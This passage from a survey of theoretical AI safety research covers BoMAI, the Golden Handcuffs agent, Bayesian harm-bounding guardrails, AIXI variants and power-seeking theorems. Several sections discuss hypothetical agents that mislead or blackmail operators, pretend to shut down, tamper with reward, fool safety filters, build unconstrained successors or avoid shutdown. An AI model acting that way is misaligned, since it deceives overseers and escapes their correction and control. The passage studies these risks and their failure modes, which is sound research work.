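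Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the prior. Each hypothesis is a program with only ℓ cells of memory while it predicts an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. The prior multiplies a program's weight by β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. A program that models only the room during an episode can put off simulating the rest of the world until the door opens. A program in which the outside world affects the current reward has to simulate that world during the episode, which should take more cells. If it takes 20 more and β is 1/2, its weight falls by a factor of about a million.

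"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls a hypothesis *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent influenced during that episode. Its main theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. An agent that plans with a benign hypothesis predicts no extra reward from affecting the outside world.

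The theorem depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*, that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. Cohen and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it. As a rough check, they looked at agents with above-median scores on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, and found that agents used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that modelling a bigger system takes more memory, but it is weak evidence about the memory-cell hypothesis, which might need only a few extra cells or use some shortcut nobody has thought of.

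A smaller β makes BoMAI safer but slows its learning. Suppose the true hypothesis uses 100 more cells than a simpler, false one. BoMAI then needs about 100 bits of evidence to prefer the true hypothesis if β is 1/2, and about 1,000 bits if β is 1/1000.

The theorem applies to a real installation only if no information can leave the room while the door is shut, by radio, vibration or any other route, and nobody has tampered with the computer. The agent would also have to compare an unlimited number of programs, which no computer can do. The result also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues suggest, in an informal argument, that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

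Even a benign BoMAI has a reason to mislead the operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues propose asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal, so that operators become better judges over time. They also consider blackmail, which the operator can defeat by doing nothing after he leaves the room, since the agent can affect the outside world only through him. But people would build BoMAI to get answers they could use, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that acting on those answers is safe.

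### Golden Handcuffs

BoMAI can only produce text in a closed room. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that acts in an ordinary environment but avoids anything unprecedented. It plans like AIXI, except that its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, for some large number L, even though the real rewards all lie between 0 and 1. If L is 999, rescaling the full range to run from 0 to 1 puts the real rewards between 0.999 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect such rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

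The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the value it expects, averaged over future steps with later ones discounted, is −1 or less. It also hands over control at random to learn from the mentor, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Each random hand-over lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

If the agent thinks there is a probability p that every reward from now on will be −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at 999, this upper bound reaches −1 when p is 0.2%. The safety proof shows that novelty is enough to produce such a probability. For any program that reads the history and halts at some moment, such as the first time the robot drives out of the loading bay, there is an environment that behaves normally until the program halts and gives a reward of −L forever afterwards. Nothing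 in the agent's experience can count against this environment before the program halts. The environment's description is only slightly longer than those of the normal environment and the halting program together, so if the halting program is short, the environment has a substantial weight.

Leike and Hutter used the same kind of threat in their dogmatic prior, where it trapped AIXI in a bad policy. Ebtekar and Cohen use it to stop the agent from doing new things on its own.

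A moment's *stopping complexity* is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly at that moment. It is low when something easily described has just happened for the first time, and usually high in the middle of a routine shift. It can also be low when nothing unusual is happening. For example, step 1,000,000 has a short description, so with a large enough L the agent will call a mentor then.

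Let E be any kind of event that a program can recognise from the agent's history, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the agent's own planning never causes E until a mentor has caused it. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L has to be about one billion. The protection fades as the event becomes familiar. With L 1,024 times larger than the minimum, only mentors can cause the first 37 occurrences, and from the 38th onwards the theorem no longer stops the agent.

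The performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never consults. For any small ε, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent's value is at least ε below the mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The agent therefore matches or beats the mentor almost all the time in the long run. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that real rewards are never negative.

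The random hand-overs take up at most T^(2/3) ln T/(4(1 − γ)) of the first T steps on average. When γ is 0.75, this bound is about 14% of the first million steps and 2% of the first billion. When γ is 0.9, it is about 35% and 5%. When γ is 0.99, it exceeds 100% of the first million steps and is still about 52% of the first billion, so a far-sighted agent may need its mentors for a very long time.

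Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps handed over for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The total is limited because every non-negative reward makes the agent less inclined to predict negative ones. But if L is the one billion from the earlier example, γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−100), the limit is about 7 trillion steps, or more than 200,000 years at one decision per second. The performance bound contains a term that grows with the cube of L, and for these values it gives no guarantee for the first 10^35 steps. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. Raising L loosens both limits, and each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L required.

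Ebtekar and Cohen say the mentors can be human operators or trusted AI policies. A mentor doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe, but must always know some safe action. In practice, a mentor would have to be ready to take over at any step, possibly in a situation that the agent or another mentor had created. If the mentors ever cause E, the guarantee for E no longer holds. If the mentors are all short programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and a large enough L then rules out all such actions. Other researchers try to get a similar effect by penalising a trained system for departing from a policy that imitates people.

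Nobody can compute the agent's policy exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If the mentors can't reach some superhuman level of performance, and a short program can recognise that level, the agent won't reach it either. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original couldn't stop the successor. The theorem rules this out only if L is large enough and a short program could recognise from the agent's history that the agent was building one.

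The Golden Handcuffs paper still predicts that this design will be more robust than a shutdown button. An agent that plans as if its button did nothing has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it. But the agent may realise that its operator would scrap it if the button seemed broken, and decide to pretend to shut down whenever someone pressed it. Pretending would lose the agent reward, so it would have a reason to gain influence over the operator. The Golden Handcuffs agent hands over control when the reward it expects falls, without waiting for anyone to press a button.

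### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail separate from the agent. For each action the agent proposes, a Bayesian predictor calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if the bound is too high. In the terms of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the predictor's theories form the world model, "no harm" is the specification, and the guardrail is the verifier.

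They compare the predictor to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. Suppose the committee has three theories about whether the robot will hit someone if it turns left. Averaging the members' opinions is risky, because the correct member may be in a minority. Listening only to the most pessimistic member is safe, but that member may have hardly any evidence.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
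|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 5.1%, which would be a serious underestimate if B or C were true. Bengio and colleagues prove two kinds of bound that do better. One is the chance of harm predicted by the theory for which probability times predicted chance of harm is largest. Here that is B, so the bound is 30%. They prove that this method eventually gives a valid bound if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The theorem doesn't include an estimate of how much data that takes, and it doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the data such an agent produces don't meet that condition.

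The other bound allows for changing behaviour. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes its own probability. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. In the example, B has 8% out of a running total of 98%, and C has 2% out of 100%. If α is 10%, only A remains and the bound is 1%. If α is 5%, B remains too and the bound is 30%. If α is 1%, all three remain and the bound is 90%.

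To be sure of keeping the true theory, the designer has to know how far its probability might fall by bad luck. The proof uses the reciprocal of that probability, which on average never rises as data from the true theory come in. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If δ is 5%, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of always keeping at least a twentieth of its prior probability. So if α is less than δ times that prior probability, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ still at 5%, α has to be below 0.05% for a true theory that starts at 1%. Under a universal prior, the true theory may well start at 2^(−100). Then α would have to be below about 4 × 10^(−32), and the guardrail would have to include theories that are almost certainly false.

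Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten known features, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features add to its reward. The reward also includes some random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. They compared their two bounds with the weighted average and with a guardrail that used the true theory, which would normally be unknown.

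With α close to 1, the second bound rarely rejected an action and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, the second bound performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound that assumes independent data was about as cautious as the second bound with a low α. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the provable bounds work better in practice than the weighted average.

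The hidden string has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%. When α was larger, the bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. But for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

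Even with a perfect bound, the limit on risk per action has to be strict, because small risks add up. The cheating guardrail had a high death rate when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, since 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million decisions, a robot would need a limit of about one in a hundred million per decision.

The predictor also has to learn what harm is from records that someone could tamper with. As with BoMAI's reward, two theories fit the data equally well while the recording works, one about when harm occurs and one about when the system records it. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering is harmful according to the theory about real harm. If one attempt succeeds, the false records will count as evidence for the wrong theory.

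In practice, the true theory would need a positive prior probability, and the predictor would have to calculate the probabilities of all the theories accurately. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these calculations, but the proofs don't cover the networks' errors. They ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit these errors. Langlois and Everitt mention that this happened to a simpler guardrail, a filter that Saunders and colleagues trained to block an agent's dangerous actions. The agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

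## From the ideal agent to one that runs inside the world

The ideal agents described so far have unlimited computing power and stand outside their environment. Researchers have mostly tried to remove these idealisations one at a time, and which theorems about AIXI no longer hold depends on which idealisation is removed.

### How incomputable AIXI is

No program can compute AIXI's actions, but a program can approach some incomputable quantities. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every given program, whether it ever halts. But a program can start with the answer "no", run the given program, and switch to "yes" if that program halts. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, although someone looking at a "no" can't tell whether it is final. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can approach it through provisional answers like these.

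Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that match the history. Suppose it has found matching programs with a total weight of 0.10, of which 0.06 predict a green light next and 0.04 a red one. The provisional probability of green is 60%. If it then finds another matching program with a weight of 0.05 that predicts red, the probability of green falls to 0.06/0.15, or 40%. The total weight it has found can only grow and never exceeds 1, so the revisions eventually become negligible.

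AIXI itself fails the test, partly because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the provisional estimates may keep changing which one is ahead, so the provisional choice never settles, even though either action would be fine. An agent that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best value can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by, say, half of ε. As the estimates settle, it stops switching.

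AIXI also fails because Hutter's original definition of value for an agent with no fixed last step counts only the futures in which the agent survives forever. If a program gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then never prints another observation, those ten rewards add nothing to the value. The agent therefore has to determine which programs will keep printing forever, and this is harder than determining whether a program will print its next observation. Instead, Leike and Hutter build up the value one step at a time, so that a reward counts once the agent has received it.

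Together, the two changes give a limit-computable version of AIXI that has an infinite horizon and comes within ε of the maximum expected reward. An agent that already knows its computable environment can come equally close with an ordinary program, so the remaining difficulty comes from weighing every possible program, not from planning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

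These theorems give no limit on how long the calculation takes. Someone who stops it after a year has a provisional action and no way to tell how good it is.

### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's 2003 paper also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must report an estimate of its future reward along with its action. AIXItl admits a program only if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the program never overestimates. Each time it acts, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

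Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits whose estimates have such a proof. The theorem doesn't cover a program that acts well but can't provably estimate its own performance, as is usual for a trained neural network. AIXItl is also impractical to run, because its computing time per action grows like t × 2^l. A length limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allows more than 10^30 programs. A computer that ran 10^18 of them per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action.

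*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that gives up universality so that it can run on an ordinary computer. Its hypotheses are *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. For example, a tree might give one probability for the next bit if the last bit was 1, but also check the bit before it if the last bit was 0. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and each extra bit of memory roughly squares the number. An algorithm called context tree weighting can calculate the exact weighted average over all of them because the trees share parts. With a memory of five bits, it updates only six nodes for each new bit.

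The agent also needs a shortcut for planning. With two actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 12 steps ahead gives about 4 × 10^15 possible futures. The agent samples some of these futures at random, choosing actions more often if they did well in earlier samples. Its estimates approach the correct values as the number of samples grows.

Veness and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions converge if the environment's next response depends only on the last n steps, the rules never change, and the agent's memory is long enough. The total squared error over b steps then grows no faster than log b, so the average error tends to zero. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, planning exactly with these predictions can bring it close to the best long-run average reward.

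AIXI's guarantee no longer holds for all other computable environments. Suppose a light flashes at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A short program generates this pattern, so AIXI would learn it after a limited number of errors. A tree that uses only the last 32 steps fails to predict the flashes from step 289 onwards, because each one comes at least 33 steps after the previous flash and the last 32 steps are all dark.

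The agent's test games included a 4 × 4 grid with a hidden goal, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy against this opponent is to play scissors until it wins with rock, then play paper once. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, this earns 0.25 per round, whereas random play averages zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that the agent can play all three games optimally with enough computing time. The agent was the first practical one built directly on AIXI, though the games are tiny by present standards.

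### A universal agent without a world model

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment and predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, whereas AIXI predicts observations and rewards and then plans. AIQI takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small share of random actions. It sees the total for an action only after a further H steps, so it can't learn from its latest actions straight away. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so the agent has seen all the rewards in one total before that predictor has to forecast the next.

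Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within ε of the best attainable value, and stays there, in every environment its predictors can handle. For ε below 1/4, no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in every computable environment. But the proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct forecast of its own rewards. Those rewards depend on what AIQI will do, so its hypotheses must include a description of its own behaviour.

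The guarantee may also take effect extremely late. Suppose ε is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has two actions. The theorem requires AIQI to round its reward totals to at least 1,000 levels, act at random at most once in 1,000 steps, and use at least 104 predictors. With exactly these values, the proof requires the predictors' remaining error to fall below about 10^(−129), because it must limit the error along paths of up to 39 steps that the agent may reach only through a long run of random actions. The random actions never stop, so AIQI has no protection against traps.

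AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 to anyone who presses the red button ten times in a row, 0.3 to anyone who starts with another button, and nothing to anyone who starts with red but later presses a different button. Both agents watch a clumsy player who completes the red sequence in only 15% of attempts. AIXI can learn the machine's rules from this and work out that it should always press red. AIQI learns only that starting with red has yielded 0.15 on average and starting with another button 0.3, so it prefers another button.

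In tests on the three games above, a computable version of AIQI outperformed the Monte Carlo agent when both had the same limited computing time. The theorem doesn't cover that version. In two of the games, it rounded its reward totals to nine levels, but the theorem requires more than ten even when ε is 1, a margin so loose that any behaviour would satisfy it.

### Networks trained to predict like Solomonoff

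A neural network can also learn to imitate universal prediction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran random programs on a universal machine for up to 1,000 steps each and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss weighs the programs as Solomonoff's method does. Training therefore converges to Solomonoff's predictor as the amount of data and the limits on the programs grow, provided the network can represent this predictor and training finds it.

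Grau-Moya and colleagues call these two conditions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal. Larger networks did better in their experiments. On data from randomly chosen suffix trees, the largest transformer, a type of network used in language models, matched the optimal predictor. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024.

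Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how Solomonoff's error bound changes when a network approximates his predictor. They measure the gap, η, as the network's extra prediction loss in bits over the whole sequence. Averaged over all environments by prior weight, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most about 0.69η. In a single environment of prior weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w.

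An example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose an environment has a weight of about one in a billion and always starts with an opening that has a probability of only one in a billion under the prior. If the next 10 million predictions after that opening are replaced with coin flips, the average loss rises by at most 10 million × one billionth, or 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. But in that environment, each coin flip adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5 million, while the bound for the ideal predictor there is about 21.

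The total is still finite, so the predictions eventually converge, but the bound becomes too large to be useful in a rare environment. Designers can improve it for tasks they care about by devoting a share λ of the training to those tasks. The excess error, averaged over them, is then on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the tasks were before. For the same reason, the choice of reference machine matters more for a network than for the ideal predictor. If programs need up to 10 extra bits to move from one machine to another, the term that depends on η can grow by a factor of about a million.

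AI tools drafted the proofs in this October 2026 preprint, and Li and Teng say they checked and revised all of them. The theorems cover only prediction. An agent's actions partly determine its history, so they could lead to an opening that was rare in its training data.

### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

Unlimited computing power would make these approximations unnecessary, but AIXI would still be outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. AIXI's own policy is also missing from its hypotheses, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

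This is a problem when, for example, two AIXIs play matching pennies, a game in which one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. This violates realisability, so the convergence theorems no longer apply.

Using computable agents doesn't solve the problem in general. If a computable agent could predict every computable opponent, one of those opponents could run the same prediction program and then do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent that can be part of its own world needs a set of hypotheses large enough to include agents like itself but small enough to avoid this contradiction. Finding such a set is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

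### Joint AIXI

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too. AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the environment's responses. Wyeth and Hutter studied *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal prior to actions and responses together, as a single sequence. Each hypothesis then describes both the agent and its environment, and each action counts as evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, but nobody had proved it.

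Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that copies the agent's action, so that 0 is followed by 0 and 1 by 1. A person would soon notice the pattern. But for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct copy doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct copies tends to zero. AIXI's usual predictor doesn't have this problem, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed prior probability, whatever actions the agent takes.

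The failure comes from the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death. At some step, joint AIXI might give a probability of 0.6 to the correct copy and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 for the possibility that nothing more will happen. If it normalises the first two probabilities to add up to 1, the correct copy gets 0.6/0.601, or 99.8%.

An earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implies that normalising always works in this environment. Wyeth and Hutter used it to show that the normalised predictor learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the environment keeps responding. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

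The original failure also may not occur in practice. It requires an incomputable sequence of actions, and the proof lets an adversary choose that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about them. In use, joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce a sequence that makes its predictor fail.

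### Reflective oracles

Researchers at MIRI found a set of hypotheses that avoids the contradiction by using an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2.

A machine could query the oracle with this question about itself and then do the opposite, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Here it answers "yes" half the time, so the machine outputs 1 half the time. This puts the probability exactly at the threshold of 1/2, where a random answer is allowed.

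*Reflective AIXI* takes all machines with access to such an oracle as its hypotheses. The agent is also such a machine, so its hypotheses can include other agents like itself. In matching pennies, two of these agents can each correctly predict that the other will play heads half the time. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this approach to formally solve the grain-of-truth problem. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling eventually play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Kim and Lee later proved a similar result for AIQI.

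The 2016 paper also showed that one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approach reflective AIXI by giving provisional answers that it keeps revising. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown as strong a result for AIXI without the ε margin, and they call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own software. The environment can contain copies of the agent, but the agent's own computation still runs outside the environment, where nothing can alter it.

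### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, an agent Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a model of its environment and a separate model of its own policy. It estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It improves its behaviour one step at a time instead of searching through long plans.

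Kim and Lee write that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They repaired the proof by having the agent occasionally act at random. This gives it some chance of following every possible path, so its predictions must become accurate along all of them. The modified agent eventually comes within ε of the best value, where ε depends on how often it acts at random. Its hypotheses must still include the true environment and its own policy, and reflective oracles can provide both.

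The repair can take a very long time to work. If the agent has two actions and picks one at random on 1% of steps, its chance of choosing any particular sequence of ten actions is only guaranteed to be at least about 10^(−23).

Meulemans and colleagues use self-prediction to study how similar agents treat each other. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a *universe* that generates the agent's own actions as well as everything else. The prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because those universes take less code to describe. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two identical agents take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents of the same size take about 2,000.

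In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But suppose the agent believes there is a probability s that the other player will make the same choice it does. Its expected score is then 3s if it cooperates and s + 5(1 − s) if it defects, so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

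Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if the true universe is among their hypotheses. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that meets the theorem's condition and includes every computable universe. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent that always defects may keep a false belief about what would happen if it cooperated, because it never tries.

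In 2012 Orseau and Ring went further and removed the boundary between agent and environment. In their most extreme model, *space-time embedded intelligence*, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. The universe can copy, damage or overwrite those bits like any others, so this model, unlike AIXI's theory, can represent an intruder who edits the agent's code. But it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The convergence theorems for AIXI assume the agent stays the same while it learns, so they don't carry over to one whose bits may change at any moment.

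### Learning when no hypothesis is true

Reflective oracles expand the set of hypotheses until it contains the truth. An agent with limited computing power can't do this, because it is smaller than the world it belongs to and can't run a complete description of it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second bit of a sequence is 0, with no prediction about the others. This hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never model the process that produces the other bits.

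Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent values a policy by its worst result over that set. Suppose the true hypothesis is that one slot machine pays between 0.4 and 0.5 per play on average, and another pays between 0.2 and 0.9. The agent prefers the first machine because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the second.

Infra-Bayesian theorems guarantee that if an agent can learn a class of hypotheses without falling into traps, it will eventually do about as well as the best worst-case result possible under any true hypothesis in that class. These theorems don't require a complete description of the environment, so they apply to worlds that AIXI's theorems can't cover.

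The current guarantees are weak, however. In the example, the agent meets its guarantee by collecting 0.4 per play from the first machine, even if the second machine pays 0.9. The guarantee is also only as strong as the partial descriptions the agent can learn. If its only true hypothesis is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0, which any policy would achieve.

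## Testing the theorems against trained systems

The theorems about reward tampering and power-seeking concern agents that always choose the option with the highest value, but language models aren't defined that way. A trained system might not pursue reward or any other goal, so it can behave as a theorem predicts for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. The post is about policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in similar situations if high reward followed it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to the rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its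 training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. Training may not distinguish such an agent from one whose goal is to complete the task. If the warehouse robot never gets a chance to rewire its scanner during training, a robot whose goal is to make deliveries gets the same reward as one whose goal is a high count, so selection favours neither. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main goal.

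Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action. In the earlier example, rewiring the scanner took five steps. If an untrained robot takes each correct step with a probability of 1%, it completes the sequence on average once in ten billion attempts. A training run of a million attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a success, and training can't reinforce something the robot never does.

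A robot that has come to value deliveries also has a reason not to tamper with the scanner. False counts would retrain it to value something else, so it would deliver fewer parcels. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the post, pointed out that an agent might still want control of its reward button to stop people from changing its values. The objection therefore counts against the reward-tampering results more than against the power-seeking theorem, which applies to goals of any kind.

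The argument is also weaker for some systems. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its existing reasoning about reward. Turner's post mentions pretraining but doesn't analyse its effects. Programs that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward are closer to AIXI than policy-gradient agents are. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward, but doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

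### How much power an agent would want

Turner and colleagues proved their power-seeking theorem for optimal policies and expected future work to extend it to learned ones. Turner had already softened an early version of the claim. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one relationship he had shown between power and what most goals favour "a bit tautological", because both depended on the same variable.

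Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound theorem of this kind would not establish a danger to humanity. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

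Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, suppose taking control of a city would raise the warehouse robot's delivery reward from 10 to 12. If its reward function also subtracts 5 for the harm to people, taking control would lower its total reward from 10 to 7, even though it would help with deliveries.

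The robot would take control if its reward function subtracted only 1 for the harm, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. It would also take control if doing so raised its delivery reward to a million, which he calls *rapid swamping*. He thinks people who predict catastrophe have to show why training would produce agents like these. The known examples of badly specified rewards and wrongly learned goals mostly involve simple systems, and none involves an error nearly as large as the argument needs. When he gave GPT-4o, an older language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do while working on a task.

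*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this may reveal little about what future agents will do. The claim is more likely to predict their behaviour if they have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Goals that training leaves open

Two later results address the gap between optimal and trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be close to optimal. It requires only that the agent's decision procedure be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its reward function or another setting can redirect its choices.

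The earlier example had one end state on the left, three on the right, and rewards of 9, 4, 2 and 1. An agent that goes to the best end state 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random, will go left 85% of the time when the 9 is on the left and right 95% of the time when the 9 is on the right. The 9 is on the right in 18 of the 24 arrangements, so the agent still favours right in most of them.

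In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals an agent might have after training. They assume the agent has learned some reward function, not necessarily the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were compatible with that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

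A goal that is compatible with training stays compatible if we change the rewards of situations that never came up in training. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or go to one of three places and stay there. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three places gives another compatible goal, under which the agent avoids shutdown. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't, so at least three quarters of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With n such places, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

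A place counts only if the agent can collect enough reward there, after discounting, to exceed a single reward from shutting down. With a discount factor of 0.9, a place where the agent can stay forever counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. A more patient agent can use places further away, so n grows.

The result answers part of Turner's objection because it doesn't require the agent to pursue the training reward. It assumes that the agent has a goal, and that training is equally likely to pick any goal compatible with it. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. If designers include shutdown in training, the reward for shutdown affects what the agent does during training, and swapping rewards may produce a goal that is no longer compatible with training.

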